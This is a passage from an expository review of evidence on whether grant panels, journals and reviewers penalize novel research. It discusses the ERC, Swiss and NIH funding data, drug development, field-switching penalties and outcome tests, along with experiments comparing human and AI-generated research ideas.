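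Two experiments suggest that much of what discussion adds to a panel's scores depends on who is on the panel. Wang describes one in which two randomly formed panels scored the same 65 proposals. After discussion, the two panels' scores agreed no more closely than the averages of their members' earlier scores had. In another experiment, modeled on NIH panels, discussion brought the members of each panel closer to each other but moved the panels further apart. If panels were simply noticing flaws that individual reviewers miss, those discussing the same proposals should find many of the same flaws and move closer together.

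Meetings may still be useful because of how reviewers prepare for them. Oxley (2025) argues in *Meetings that matter* that panel members review applications more systematically when they expect to discuss them with colleagues, because their reputations are at stake. If so, the individual scores at Novo Nordisk might have been worse if no panel meeting had been planned.

Panels can't be the whole explanation, however, because the medical-school evaluators never met and still penalized the most novel proposals. They also never saw the authors' names, which most funders show to reviewers. A reviewer who knows that a strange idea comes from a respected laboratory may judge it less harshly.

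### The idea or the person

Researchers often can't get hold of proposals, so they ask whether applicants with a history of novel work do worse. The largest study of this kind looks at the European Research Council (ERC), which the European Union set up in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) analyzed about 8,700 applications from the ERC's first seven years. They scored a paper's novelty by the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from distant fields. They called an applicant highly novel if at least one of their papers from the previous five years was among the most novel 1% in its field. About 14% of applicants met this definition.

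The raw success rates showed no strong penalty, but one appeared when the researchers compared applicants with similar numbers of publications in the same field, country and year. This is probably because people who publish a lot are more likely both to have written at least one highly novel paper and to win a grant, which hides the penalty in the raw rates.

The table converts the estimates into chances of success for an applicant who would have a 10% chance, close to the ERC's average, with no highly novel or highly cited paper. "Highly cited" means among the top 1% in the field.

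| Applicant's papers from the previous five years | Chance of a grant |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| At least one highly novel, none highly cited | 7% |
| At least one of each | 15% |
| At least one highly cited, none highly novel | 20% |

Applicants gained much more from a highly cited record than they lost from a novel one. But even among highly cited applicants, those with a novel record did worse, even though the funder's stated purpose was to back risky research.

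The panels could have produced this result without having any opinion about novelty. Novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals and take longer to attract citations, so a panel member who skims a list of publications may see a weaker record. Veugelers and colleagues therefore expected a larger penalty in the first round, when panels see a short proposal and a CV, than in the second, when they read the full proposal. The penalty was about the same size in both rounds, which is some evidence against this explanation.

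Their finding that the penalty was larger for early-career applicants than for established ones is less secure, because the difference between the statistical model's estimates for the two groups, 0.21 and 0.17, is well within the margin of error. The final version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), replaced "risky" with "novel" in the title, which was sensible because the study never measured the risk of a proposal. Franzoni and Veugelers add that early-career applicants at top institutions did not face the penalty. *The geography of novel and atypical research* reports a similar pattern in Japan, where competitive grants were associated with more novel work only among high-status scientists, and with less novel work among the others.

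The penalty looks larger in Switzerland. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) examines SINERGIA, a Swiss program that funds teams pursuing breakthroughs. Between 2008 and 2012, the program received 255 applications and funded 45% of them. After adjustment for the team's record and the size of the request, applications whose lead applicant had recently published a novel paper scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale and were 31 percentage points less likely to be funded.

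These figures include only about 35 applications with a novel lead applicant. About 10 of them won, compared with 104 of the other 220, a difference of 19 percentage points before any adjustment. If four or five decisions had gone the other way, most of that difference would have disappeared. The estimate for the grade is barely distinguishable from zero.

Teams in which up to a third of the members were novel scientists did no worse than teams with none, but those with more than two-thirds did much worse. This pattern resembles the journals' preference for a little novelty in a conventional setting.

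Ayoubi and colleagues counted a new combination of journals as novel only if at least 20 papers reused it within five years. The applicants they labeled novel had therefore made combinations that other scientists later found useful, so it is harder to argue that the committee was just rejecting cranks. But a good idea three years ago doesn't guarantee that the next proposal is good. Novel scientists were also more likely to apply in the first place. If they submitted weaker proposals than their more cautious colleagues would have, they would win less often even if the committee ignored novelty. In a later article, Ayoubi and colleagues write that the Swiss funder has since made its requirements for novelty more explicit to try to overcome the bias.

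How well an applicant's record can stand in for the proposal depends on what panels read. *Do Grant Proposal Texts Matter for Funding Decisions?* (2025), from the Research on Research Institute, describes an experiment by the Dutch Research Council in a competition for early-career grants of 800,000 euros. Half of the panelists, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Leaving out the full proposal made no detectable difference to how panelists ranked the applicants. If other panels work the same way, studies of applicants' records may capture much of what drives funding decisions, although one paragraph can be enough to reveal that an idea is strange.

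Franzoni and Veugelers conclude from studies like these that funders consistently put potential breakthrough research at a disadvantage. Wang cites a review of 105 studies that reached a similar conclusion about grant review. "Consistently" is too strong, because in one of the studies Franzoni and Veugelers list, French scientists with a history of novel work applied more often to programs meant for new areas but were no more likely to win. That is disappointing for such a program, but it isn't a penalty. Almost none of these studies can show whether the novel proposals were as good as the ones that beat them.

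The record of funded and rejected proposals may also miss part of the effect, because scientists learn what funders like, and review scores can't show a penalty on ideas that nobody submits. Early-career applicants who were rejected in the ERC's second round later published less work that was highly novel than they had before. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that these applicants were preparing safer proposals for their next attempt.

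### Novelty when the odds are held fixed

A single score combines what evaluators think of an idea's novelty with what they think of its chances of success. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected separate ratings of the two in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They had AI language models propose hypotheses based on the puzzles in recent preprints, then asked the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate five hypotheses each. The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. The analysis uses 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

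Each additional point of probability raised willingness by 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. So when two hypotheses seemed equally likely and feasible, scientists preferred the more novel one. But offsetting a one-point drop in probability took about 2.6 extra points of novelty.

Bao and colleagues call this risk aversion, but that doesn't follow, because someone who cares only about the average outcome also prefers a likely hypothesis to an unlikely one. If a true hypothesis is worth 10 and a false one nothing, raising the probability that it is true from 20% to 30% raises its average value from 2 to 3. To show risk aversion, the researchers would have to know how much more valuable the novel hypotheses would be if true.

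The ratings show how people who like novelty can still penalize novel ideas, because those ideas seem less likely to be true. The more a hypothesis resembled a scientist's own, the less novel and more probable the scientist thought it was, and the more willing they were to pursue it. In the NIH renewal decisions, reviewers similarly favored novel grants but turned down risky ones. In the medical-school experiment, each evaluator gave only one score, for impact, so nobody can tell how much of the 2.67 points came from lower expectations and how much from discomfort with the idea.

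The scientists knew that AI had produced the hypotheses, and they could say they would pursue one without committing to it. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, however they rated them, which may reflect their attitude to AI more than the quality of the ideas. The estimated weight on novelty could also be too high if the scientists tended to call an idea novel when they liked it, as conference reviewers seem to do.

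Holding probability fixed also hides any bias in the probability estimates themselves. Suppose a scientist gives a novel hypothesis a 10% chance of being true when hypotheses like it prove true 20% of the time. If the scientist then treats it like a familiar hypothesis with a 10% chance, the analysis will find no novelty penalty, even though the scientist has underestimated its chance of being true by half. To detect this error, researchers would have to test the hypotheses and count how many are true.

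## How often novel work fails and how well it does when it succeeds

The usual argument for marking down novel ideas is that most of them fail. That may be true, but most familiar ideas may fail too, and a novel idea may achieve more when it works. Suppose that a share p of ideas succeed, that a success is worth v on average, and that failures are worth nothing. Novel ideas then deserve a lower average score only if

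p(novel) × v(novel) < p(familiar) × v(familiar)

If familiar ideas succeed 40% of the time and a success is worth 10, each familiar idea is worth 4 on average. If a novel success is worth 20, novel ideas that succeed 20% of the time are also worth 4 on average, so no discount is warranted even though 80% of them fail. If 10% succeeded, they would be worth 2 on average, and the warranted discount would be 2.

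Researchers rarely know all four numbers. They can usually track only the ideas that ended in a paper or a patent, so they estimate v, mostly from citations, but must guess p.

### Citations to published work

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, sorted biomedical papers by the chemicals they mention, using a database of about 6.5 million abstracts. A "repeat" paper covers only pairs of chemicals that earlier papers had connected. A "new" paper connects two known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" introduces a chemical not previously in the database. Over their first three years, repeat papers averaged 8.4 citations, new ones 11.0 and jumps 12.9. Citations also varied more for the rarer kinds of work.

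Foster and colleagues could not see how many projects of each kind had failed, so they calculated how often jumps and new connections would have to succeed to earn as many citations per project as repeats. Jumps would have to succeed at least 65% as often as repeats (8.38 / 12.90 = 0.65), so if 90% of repeat projects led to a paper, at least 58.5% of jumps would have to. New connections would have to succeed at least 76% as often as repeats. They thought it unlikely that the real success rates were this close, and concluded that a scientist who wants citations should stick to repeats.

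That conclusion rests on a guess about failure, though later accounts tend to present it as a finding. Franzoni and Veugelers, for example, write that Foster and colleagues found jumps more likely to fail. Another figure has also been misread. Repeats made up about 86% of the connections in the published papers, six times as many as the other kinds combined. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) took this to mean that scientists were six times more likely to do repeat research, while Franzoni and her coauthors took it to mean that such work was six times more likely to get into print. The figure supports neither reading, because it depends on both how often scientists tried each kind of work and how often they succeeded.

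Foster and colleagues found that papers by the winners of 137 scientific prizes introduced new chemicals more often than papers by other scientists. This doesn't show that introducing new chemicals is worth the risk, because scientists whose risky work fails don't win prizes for it. The researchers leave open whether the winners took more risks, chose them better or were luckier.

Three years may also be too short to judge novel work. In *A Cautionary Tale in the Quest for Novelty*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed the citations of 1,056,936 papers from 2001 for 14 years. They measured novelty by new pairs of cited journals, as they later did for ERC applicants. Only 11% of the papers had any new pair. The most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds of becoming a "big hit", defined as being among the 1% most cited in their field and year, than comparable papers with no new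 pair. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.4%.

In the first three years, however, the highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. From the fourth year they were more likely to be, and their lead kept growing. A funder that checked its record after three years would conclude that novel papers produce fewer hits, even though they produce more over 14 years. Foster and colleagues' three-year counts may therefore understate the value of jumps, although a new chemical and a new pair of journals are different kinds of novelty.

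The citation counts of highly novel papers were also 15% more dispersed. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, novel papers were cited more on average, and were more likely both to become highly cited and to get few or no citations. The additional highly cited papers owed their success to citations from other fields, while novel papers were not clearly more likely to be highly cited in their own field. A panel of specialists might correctly remember that such papers had rarely made much difference to the panel's own field, and so underestimate how much they mattered elsewhere.

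How much of a paper is novel also matters. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) used the measure of unusual and typical journal pairs that Teplitskiy and colleagues later applied to journal submissions. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the most cited papers were highly conventional, with a small unusual part. Journal editors favor papers of this kind, so they are choosing the sort that other scientists go on to cite. But this result is not evidence that work that is unusual throughout does well, and that is the kind the medical-school evaluators marked down most.

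The evidence on inventions is less favorable to novelty. *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (Fleming, 2001) studied how often later patents cite earlier ones and found that inventors who try new components and new combinations produce less useful inventions on average. Their results also vary more, so they can include both failures and breakthroughs. Fleming identified combinations from the categories the patent office assigns to each invention (AcaWiki, *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*).

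Fleming also found that combinations became less useful once inventors had used them many times. Heavy reuse of components eventually went with more variation in results, contrary to his prediction that familiar components would make results more predictable. An inventor hoping for a breakthrough might therefore do best to combine well-known parts in a new way, which resembles the pattern in the most cited papers.

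Another way of measuring novelty, by whether an invention starts a new topic, identifies different inventions. Kaplan and Vakili, in *The double edged sword of recombination in breakthrough innovation*, analyzed the text of 2,826 nanotechnology patents to find the ones that did. These patents tended to come from inventors who searched close to what they already knew, while the most cited patents drew on a broader range of knowledge. An evaluator who judges novelty by breadth will therefore associate novelty with useful inventions, but may miss many of the patents that started a new topic.

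### Projects that leave no paper

Suppose funders support 100 familiar projects and 100 novel ones. The novel projects lead to a paper less often, but their papers get 30% more citations, which is about the premium for papers on new connections between chemicals.

| | Familiar | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 100 | 100 |
| Projects that lead to a paper | 90 | 60 |
| Citations per paper | 10 | 13 |
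| Total citations | 900 | 780 |
| Citations per project | 9.0 | 7.8 |

Novelty carries a 30% premium per paper but a 13% deficit per project. The novel projects would do better overall than the familiar ones only if at least 70 of them led to a paper. A reviewer who scores the average novel proposal slightly below the average familiar one may therefore be right, even though that score looks wrong when judged by published papers alone.

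Leaving out failed projects can hide a shortage of big hits from novel work in the same way. If 90% of familiar projects and 60% of novel ones are published, 1,000 projects of each kind would produce 900 familiar papers and 600 novel ones. If 1% of the familiar papers and 1.4% of the novel ones become hits, the familiar projects produce 9 hits and the novel ones 8.4, because the novel papers' higher hit rate doesn't make up for their smaller number.

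Costs can reverse the result again. If scientists abandon failing projects after spending a quarter of what a finished project costs, the 100 novel projects cost as much as 70 finished ones and earn 11.1 citations per finished project's cost. The familiar projects cost as much as 92.5 finished ones and earn only 9.7. Novelty remains the better investment as long as a failure costs less than about 57% of a finished project. A funder that pays the whole grant up front and never gets any of it back should use the citations per project in the table, but one that can stop paying should use citations per unit of money spent.

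To get real figures, researchers would have to either follow projects from the start, including those that nobody writes up, or carry out a set of ideas regardless of what reviewers thought of them, as one experiment did with human and AI research ideas.

### Drug candidates

The record of drug development is closer to complete, because companies must file an application with the US Food and Drug Administration before testing a drug on people. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development*, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou measured how much each drug candidate's chemical structure overlaps with that of the most similar earlier candidate. Zocor, for example, shares 82% of its structural features with Mevacor, an earlier drug of the same type, so it does not count as novel.

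Their analysis of approvals covers 19,127 records of drug candidates. Among candidates from the same firm and period that targeted the same disease, each additional standard deviation of novelty was associated with a 4.4 percentage point lower chance of approval. About 18% of all candidates win approval, so this amounts to about a quarter fewer successes. The difference arises before Phase 3, the last major stage of human trials. Among candidates that reached Phase 3, novel ones had no clear disadvantage.

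Novel drugs therefore fail more often, but investors seem to expect the successes to make up for it. Companies patent a molecule long before they know whether it works. When the patent office grants the patent, the change in the company's share price gives a rough estimate of what investors think the drug is worth, after allowing for the chance that it will fail and the cost of developing it. Each standard deviation increase in novelty went with a patent value about 9.8% higher, give or take 8 percentage points.

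Among approved drugs, the same increase in novelty went with about 20% more value. Combined with a success rate 24% lower, that makes the average value per candidate about 9% lower (0.76 × 1.20 = 0.91). Novel drugs could still be the better investment if companies learn more from their failures, or if novel candidates tend to fail before the company has paid for the largest trials. The two figures also come from different samples. The patent values cover only 701 candidates from publicly traded companies, which may fail less often than the rest. Those values are also based on share prices, which reflect what investors expect, so the patents would look just as valuable if investors simply overrated novelty.

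When Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, began to cover more prescription drugs, some companies could expect much higher profits from drugs they already sold. Krieger and colleagues compared these companies with similar ones that stood to gain less. The companies that stood to gain more started developing more novel drugs, including drugs for children and young adults, but showed no clear increase in close copies of existing drugs. The additional drugs were also more valuable on average. This suggests that companies had been passing up promising novel drugs because they feared running short of cash, not because they had run out of good ones.

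Even this record leaves out candidates that companies dropped after the first laboratory tests. If novel molecules fail those tests more often, their true success rate is lower than it appears, although failures at that stage cost little. Chemical structure is also an imperfect guide to what a drug does. For example, doctors often treat Crestor and Lipitor as interchangeable, although their structures differ.

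### New to the field or new to the author

The strongest evidence against novelty comes from studies of researchers who change direction. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill and colleagues examined 26 million papers and 1.7 million US patents. Musser reports that just over 7% of papers by researchers established in a discipline reached the 5% most cited, compared with 2% of papers by newcomers to it. The gap was even wider for the top 1% and the top 0.1%. The further authors moved from their earlier work, the worse their papers did. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers had both a higher risk of being ignored and a better chance of becoming hits, but pivoting seems to bring only the higher risk.

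But work can be new to its author without being new to anyone else. A physicist who runs a standard genetics experiment has pivoted a long way, even if the result is routine. Warren and Marshall's ulcer hypothesis, on the other hand, was new to nearly everyone, but Warren noticed the bacteria while doing the pathology he had trained for.

Hill and colleagues think that scientists who pivot face a penalty mainly because a new field is hard to learn. Younger and older scientists faced the same penalty, though researchers who lack a reputation might be expected to lose less by moving. Scientists who switched to COVID-19 research faced it too, even though the pandemic gave many of them a good reason to move. Pivoting papers also cited unusual combinations of earlier work and drew little on existing knowledge in the new field. Some papers that look novel by their references may therefore just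 be by people who don't yet know the literature.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern among students, who have less to lose by changing fields. It covered 171,347 applications to PhD programs at a large US university, 38.5% of them from people applying outside the subject of their last degree. About 15% of all applicants were admitted. Those who made an average-sized change of field were 0.8 percentage points less likely to get in than similar applicants who stayed in theirs.

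Pivoters who enrolled also took longer to finish. At any given time, they were on average about 11% less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in the same field, though the data are consistent with anything from 1% to 19%. The two groups had similar numbers of publications and citations. Pivoters were not clearly more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort, so Xiang and colleagues found no sign that changing fields was a "high risk, high reward" strategy. But the top fifth is a broad group, so this test would probably miss a slight increase in the chance of one extraordinary discovery in a thousand careers.

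The penalty may disappear when a field changes so much that old expertise loses its value. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studies scientists during the rise of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, and describes a "rigidity penalty". The less a scientist's new work overlapped with their earlier work, the greater its impact, yet most scientists kept a moderate overlap. This is one field, chosen after the outcome was known, and a reviewer in 2010 would have struggled to tell deep learning from other techniques with enthusiastic supporters. Still, it shows that a base rate from a stable period can mislead reviewers when a field is changing quickly.

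### What the record justifies

Nearly all these studies measure success by citations, which causes two problems. First, citations come from the same community whose judgment is in question. If scientists are wary of unfamiliar work when they review proposals, they may also be slow to read and cite it, and a low citation count would then reflect the same bias it seems to justify. Second, citations are a poor measure of how much a discovery matters. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's 2005 paper on modified RNA led to two of the main COVID-19 vaccines, but Franzoni and her coauthors note that it took ten years to collect its first 500 citations. That is a high count by most standards, but thousands of papers that didn't lead to a vaccine have as many.

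| Kind of work | Average result compared with familiar work | Spread or top results | Failures counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with new pairs of cited journals (Wang and colleagues) | Higher after 14 years | Wider spread, more hits | No |
| Papers that introduce new chemicals (Foster and colleagues) | Higher per paper, unknown per project | Wider spread | No |
| Patents with new combinations (Fleming) | Lower | Wider spread | No |
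| Chemically novel drugs (Krieger and colleagues) | Fewer approvals, higher patent value | Larger rewards for approved drugs | Mostly |
| Papers by authors who have changed direction (Hill and colleagues) | Lower | Fewer hits | No |
| PhD students who have changed field (Xiang and colleagues) | Slower to graduate, similar citations | No clear difference | Yes, after enrollment |

On this evidence, reviewers have good grounds to expect less on average from researchers who are new to a field and from inventions that use untried combinations. The discount for newcomers shouldn't extend to a specialist who proposes something new to the field, and it may not be warranted for a newcomer who brings in an experienced collaborator. Published papers that combine distant sources have more varied results than other papers, but no worse on average. The proposals behind them may do worse on average, but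 nobody has counted the ones that failed. Current evidence supports a lower estimate of a novel drug's chance of approval, but not of its value.

Reviewers have more reason to trust a high score when the true value of ideas varies more, but the measured difference in variation between novel and familiar work is small. Suppose the merit of the novel ideas in the earlier shrinkage example varied 15% more than that of the familiar ones, in line with the citations in Wang and colleagues' data. The best estimate for a novel idea with a reading of 8 would then rise only from 5.6 to 5.7, still well below the familiar idea's 6.5. The true difference in variation could be larger, since the citation data leave out projects that produced nothing.

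## Testing whether the penalty is larger than the odds justify

The record of novel work shows roughly what evaluators should expect, but not whether a particular panel expected too little. To test that, researchers have to compare the panel's decisions with how the ideas later turned out, which they usually know only for the ideas the panel accepted.

### How accepted ideas turn out

The outcome test, inspired by the economist Gary Becker's 1950s work on discrimination, needs only the accepted cases. If a bank dislikes a group of borrowers and lends only to the safest of them, those borrowers will repay their loans more often than the bank's other customers do. Similarly, if a panel demands more from novel proposals than from familiar ones, the novel proposals it accepts should turn out better.

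Franzoni and Veugelers describe a British study in which interdisciplinary teams that applied to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council were less likely to win funding, but those that won tended to be more successful. The interdisciplinary teams seem to have had to meet a higher standard to get funded.

Researchers usually compare the average value of accepted ideas, but a difference in averages may not mean that one group faced a higher bar, because a bar sets the value of the weakest idea a panel accepts. In the table below, evaluators know exactly what each idea is worth, the values of the ideas in each group follow a bell curve, and only the last group faces a higher bar.

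| Group | Average value | Standard deviation | Bar | Share accepted | Average value of accepted ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16% | 1.53 |
| Novel, more varied | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 1.90 |
| Novel, more varied but worse on average | −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 9% | 1.70 |
| Novel, held to a higher bar | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 11% | 1.73 |

Novel ideas vary more in value than familiar ones. When both must clear the same bar, the novel ideas that pass are worth 1.90 on average and the familiar ones 1.53, because more of the novel ideas are far above the bar. Someone using the outcome test would wrongly infer a bias against novel ideas.

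The panel accepts these novel ideas more often than familiar ones, which a careful researcher might take as evidence that it isn't biased against them. That check fails if the novel ideas are also worse on average. The panel then accepts fewer of them, and the accepted ones do better, as in the British study, even though every idea faces the same bar. The figures are almost identical to those for novel ideas that face a higher bar.

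The test can also miss a real penalty. In the earlier shrinkage example, novel ideas are as good and as varied as familiar ones but harder to judge, and the funder accepts any idea whose best estimate is above 6. The familiar ideas it accepts are worth 6.3 on average and the novel ones 6.2, because few estimates for novel ideas rise far above the bar. If the funder raised the bar for novel ideas to 6.18, it would accept two-thirds fewer of them, but both averages would be 6.3 and the test would show no penalty.

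Comparing proposals that received the same score avoids much of this problem. If novel and familiar proposals both scored 7 and the novel ones did better, reviewers scored the novel ones too low, however much the results vary within each group. But outside researchers rarely get to see scores. According to Azoulay and Greenblatt, the NIH destroys individual reviewers' scores to protect the reviewers' confidentiality.

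### Risky grants at the NIH

Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore studied renewals, using 103,164 cycles of the NIH's standard research grant between 1980 and 2015. A cycle is a funding period, typically three or four years, after which the scientist can compete for another. About 45% of the cycles led to a renewal.

They measured each grant's risk in four ways, using the papers it had produced. The table shows how many percentage points lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest group than for the safest, among scientists with similar records at similar institutions whose grants went to the same panel. The last column also adjusts for the number of papers and the journals that published them.

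| Measure | What counts as risky | Renewal penalty | Penalty after adjusting for papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 | 4.3 |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but not the research it built on | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Pivoting | Many keyword pairs that the scientist had not used in the previous five years | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Standing out | Many keyword pairs missing from other grants in the same area that year | 4.0 | 3.0 |

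It isn't obvious which column to use. A panel has a fair reason to turn down a risky project that has produced few good papers, and the last column adjusts for that. But the adjustment can introduce a new distortion, because a scientist whose risky project produced as much as a colleague's safe one may be more able, and so should perhaps win renewal more often.

The largest penalty, for disruption, comes mostly from the high renewal rate of the least disruptive grants. Grants whose most disruptive paper ranked in the bottom tenth of all biomedical papers had a renewal rate 8.9 percentage points higher than those in the middle. The rate for grants with a paper in the top tenth was only 2.2 points lower than in the middle and, after adjustment for their papers, slightly higher. Reviewers seem to have rewarded conventional work more than they punished disruptive work.

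Novel grants had an advantage in renewals about as large as the penalty for risk. If the NIH has an excess penalty, it therefore falls on risky work rather than on novelty itself.

Azoulay and Greenblatt examined where the penalty for risk is steepest to judge whether it is too large. They argue that funders should tolerate risk most when they know least about what a project might be worth, because a trial then has the most option value. But scientists on their first such grant generally faced a steeper penalty, while members of the National Academy of Sciences seemed to face a milder one. The penalty for pivoting was also about 58% steeper for grants of above-average novelty, though the penalty for disruption did not clearly differ between more and less novel grants. The original abstract said that novelty magnified the penalty, but the revised one says only that the penalty "tends to be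 sharper" for novel research.

A steeper penalty for newcomers can be justified. Suppose a grant turns out 2 points worse than expected, and a single grant measures a scientist's ability with a typical error of 2 points. If the panel knows an established scientist's ability to within about 1 point, the shrinkage rule gives the new result a weight of 0.2, and the panel should lower its estimate by 0.4 points. For a newcomer whose ability is uncertain by 2 points, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate should fall by a full point. If risky grants disappoint more often, taking risks will lower newcomers' standing with the panel more, even when the panel reasons perfectly.

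Azoulay and Greenblatt also ran an outcome test, counting how often patents cited the papers that came from renewed grants. The most disruptive grants had more than twice as many patent citations as those in the middle. Grants with the most extreme outcomes had 46% more, and those of scientists who had pivoted furthest had 36% more. For grants that stood out most, the advantage was small and could be due to chance.

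The exception appeared when they adjusted for each grant's papers. Grants with extreme outcomes then no longer had the most patent citations, and those with the narrowest range had about 64% more than the middle group. One likely reason is that the gap between a grant's best and worst paper tends to grow with the number of papers, so a productive laboratory will look risky by this measure and also attract more patent citations.

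The test also appears to count citations to the papers the panel had just reviewed, not to those the renewed grant later produced. In a separate check, greater risk was also associated with better results in the next cycle, except that scientists who had pivoted published fewer papers. Azoulay and Greenblatt find this check less convincing because it largely uses past publications and citations to predict later ones.

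The outcome test's basic flaw also applies here. If risky grants are more varied and worse on average, a fair panel will renew fewer of them, and those it renews will do better. That explanation fits extreme outcomes well, since they are themselves a measure of spread. It fits pivoting less well, because Hill and colleagues found fewer hits among pivoting papers, which does not suggest a wider spread. For pivoting, the renewal penalty and the lead in patents also remain after adjusting for papers. If the NIH penalizes any kind of risk too heavily, pivoting is the best candidate.

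Even there the evidence is indirect. Azoulay and Greenblatt call their results correlations, not causal effects, although hidden factors would have to matter more than the ones they adjusted for to explain the penalties away. They also had to infer risk from the grants' results. The revised abstract defines risk taking as a choice a scientist makes beforehand, but the measures still include how widely other researchers cited the papers years later, which no panel could have known. The data also leave out grants that produced no papers, perhaps the clearest sign of a failed gamble. Azoulay (2023), in *Scientific risk-taking and grant funding*, adds that nobody had checked the four measures against outside evidence such as experts' opinions of what is risky.

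The data cover only funded grants, so they also can't separate scientists who lost a renewal competition from those who never entered it. Azoulay and Greenblatt think most scientists apply, because 34.5% of renewal applications succeeded in 2015 and 35.9% of the grants in their data won renewal that year. But applicants who fail can revise their proposals and try again. If only 60% of scientists applied and each could try twice, about 34% of all grants would still win renewal. Scientists who pivot may be more likely to move on to something else instead of applying.

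That explanation is a little less likely because scientists faced about the same penalty for pivoting even if they had announced a change of direction in their original proposal and a panel had approved it.

### Why a mistaken penalty can last

A panel that misjudges familiar ideas will soon find out because it funds so many of them, but it has much less chance to learn about the ideas it avoids. Jerker Denrell and James March explored this problem in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never sat on any stove again, even a cold one.

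Suppose familiar ideas always return 5, while novel ones return 60 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 6. Many funders each try five novel ideas and give up on novelty for good if all five fail, which will happen to 59% of them. The other 41% see at least one success in five, so novel ideas look at least twice as promising to them as they are. But these funders keep trying novel ideas, and their estimate gradually falls towards the true figure of 10%. The funders who gave up never correct their estimate, because they gather no more evidence. Most funders therefore end up avoiding the kind of idea that is worth more on average, and their own experience seems to support that choice.

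If every funder had tried 20 novel ideas before deciding, only 12% would have given up.

The hot stove effect explains how a wrong penalty could persist, but it is not evidence that the penalty is wrong, because a funder that correctly avoids bad ideas also stops seeing how they turn out.

Funders can learn something about the ideas they reject because, as Boudreau and colleagues noted, scientists pursue many of them anyway. A funder could look up how these projects turned out, though they are the ones the scientists believed in most, and they may have had less money than funded projects.

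Scientists' habits can also prolong a penalty after its cause has disappeared. Franzoni and Veugelers describe research by Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström in which PhD students picked up their supervisors' attitude to risk and kept it for ten years after their training, even if they changed topics and institutions. If a funder stopped penalizing bold proposals, it might therefore not receive many more of them for a decade.

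Funders don't always back risky research, even when it has produced good results. Between 1990 and 2006, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) let its program directors fund risky projects without outside review. Franzoni and Veugelers report that an evaluation found the program highly successful in producing transformative research. Yet the directors spent only a small part of the money available. They may have been too timid, or they may have seen few other proposals worth funding. The success of the projects they chose doesn't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that the outcome test fails.

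### When evaluators overrate novelty

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas regardless of reviewers' ratings, so the results were not limited to ideas that reviewers favored.

The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In an earlier study, human experts had written some of the ideas and an AI system had generated others. Reviewers who didn't know which were which had rated the AI ideas as more novel and better overall. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea in a subject they knew. The AI had generated 24 of these ideas and people had written 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper on each idea. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without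 knowing where the ideas came from.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more points than the human ones on all four scores. They ended up scoring lower, but with only 43 projects the difference could be due to chance. If the AI ideas stand for novel ones, the original reviewers gave novelty a bonus of 0.8 points overall when a discount of nearly 0.6 would have been right, which makes the excess penalty about −1.3.

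Random error in the first scores can't easily explain the drop. The optimizer's curse affects ideas chosen for their high scores, but Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within each subject. Random errors would have largely cancelled out across the 24 AI ideas, so the reviewers must have overrated those ideas systematically.

One reviewer found an AI idea hard to judge and wrote that it would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful". A score given on that assumption leaves out the chance that the idea won't work. The reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed weaknesses that the reviewers who saw only the ideas had mostly overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs.

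Si and colleagues randomized where an idea came from, not how novel it was, so this was not a pure test of novelty. AI ideas may differ from human ones in many other ways. For example, six of the AI ideas called for human judging of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. The AI ideas' novelty scores also fell by more than a point, so some of them had only looked new. The reviewers may have been right to value novelty but bad at recognizing it.

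The AI ideas came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas that current AI produces. Its findings about reviewers are less likely to become outdated. Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly related in most cases, and the AI ideas that had excited reviewers most tended to be less exciting afterward. Expert reviewers could not tell in advance which short-term projects in their own field would work, so it is hard to justify any fixed adjustment for novelty, up or down, from their impressions alone.

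### Measuring calibration directly

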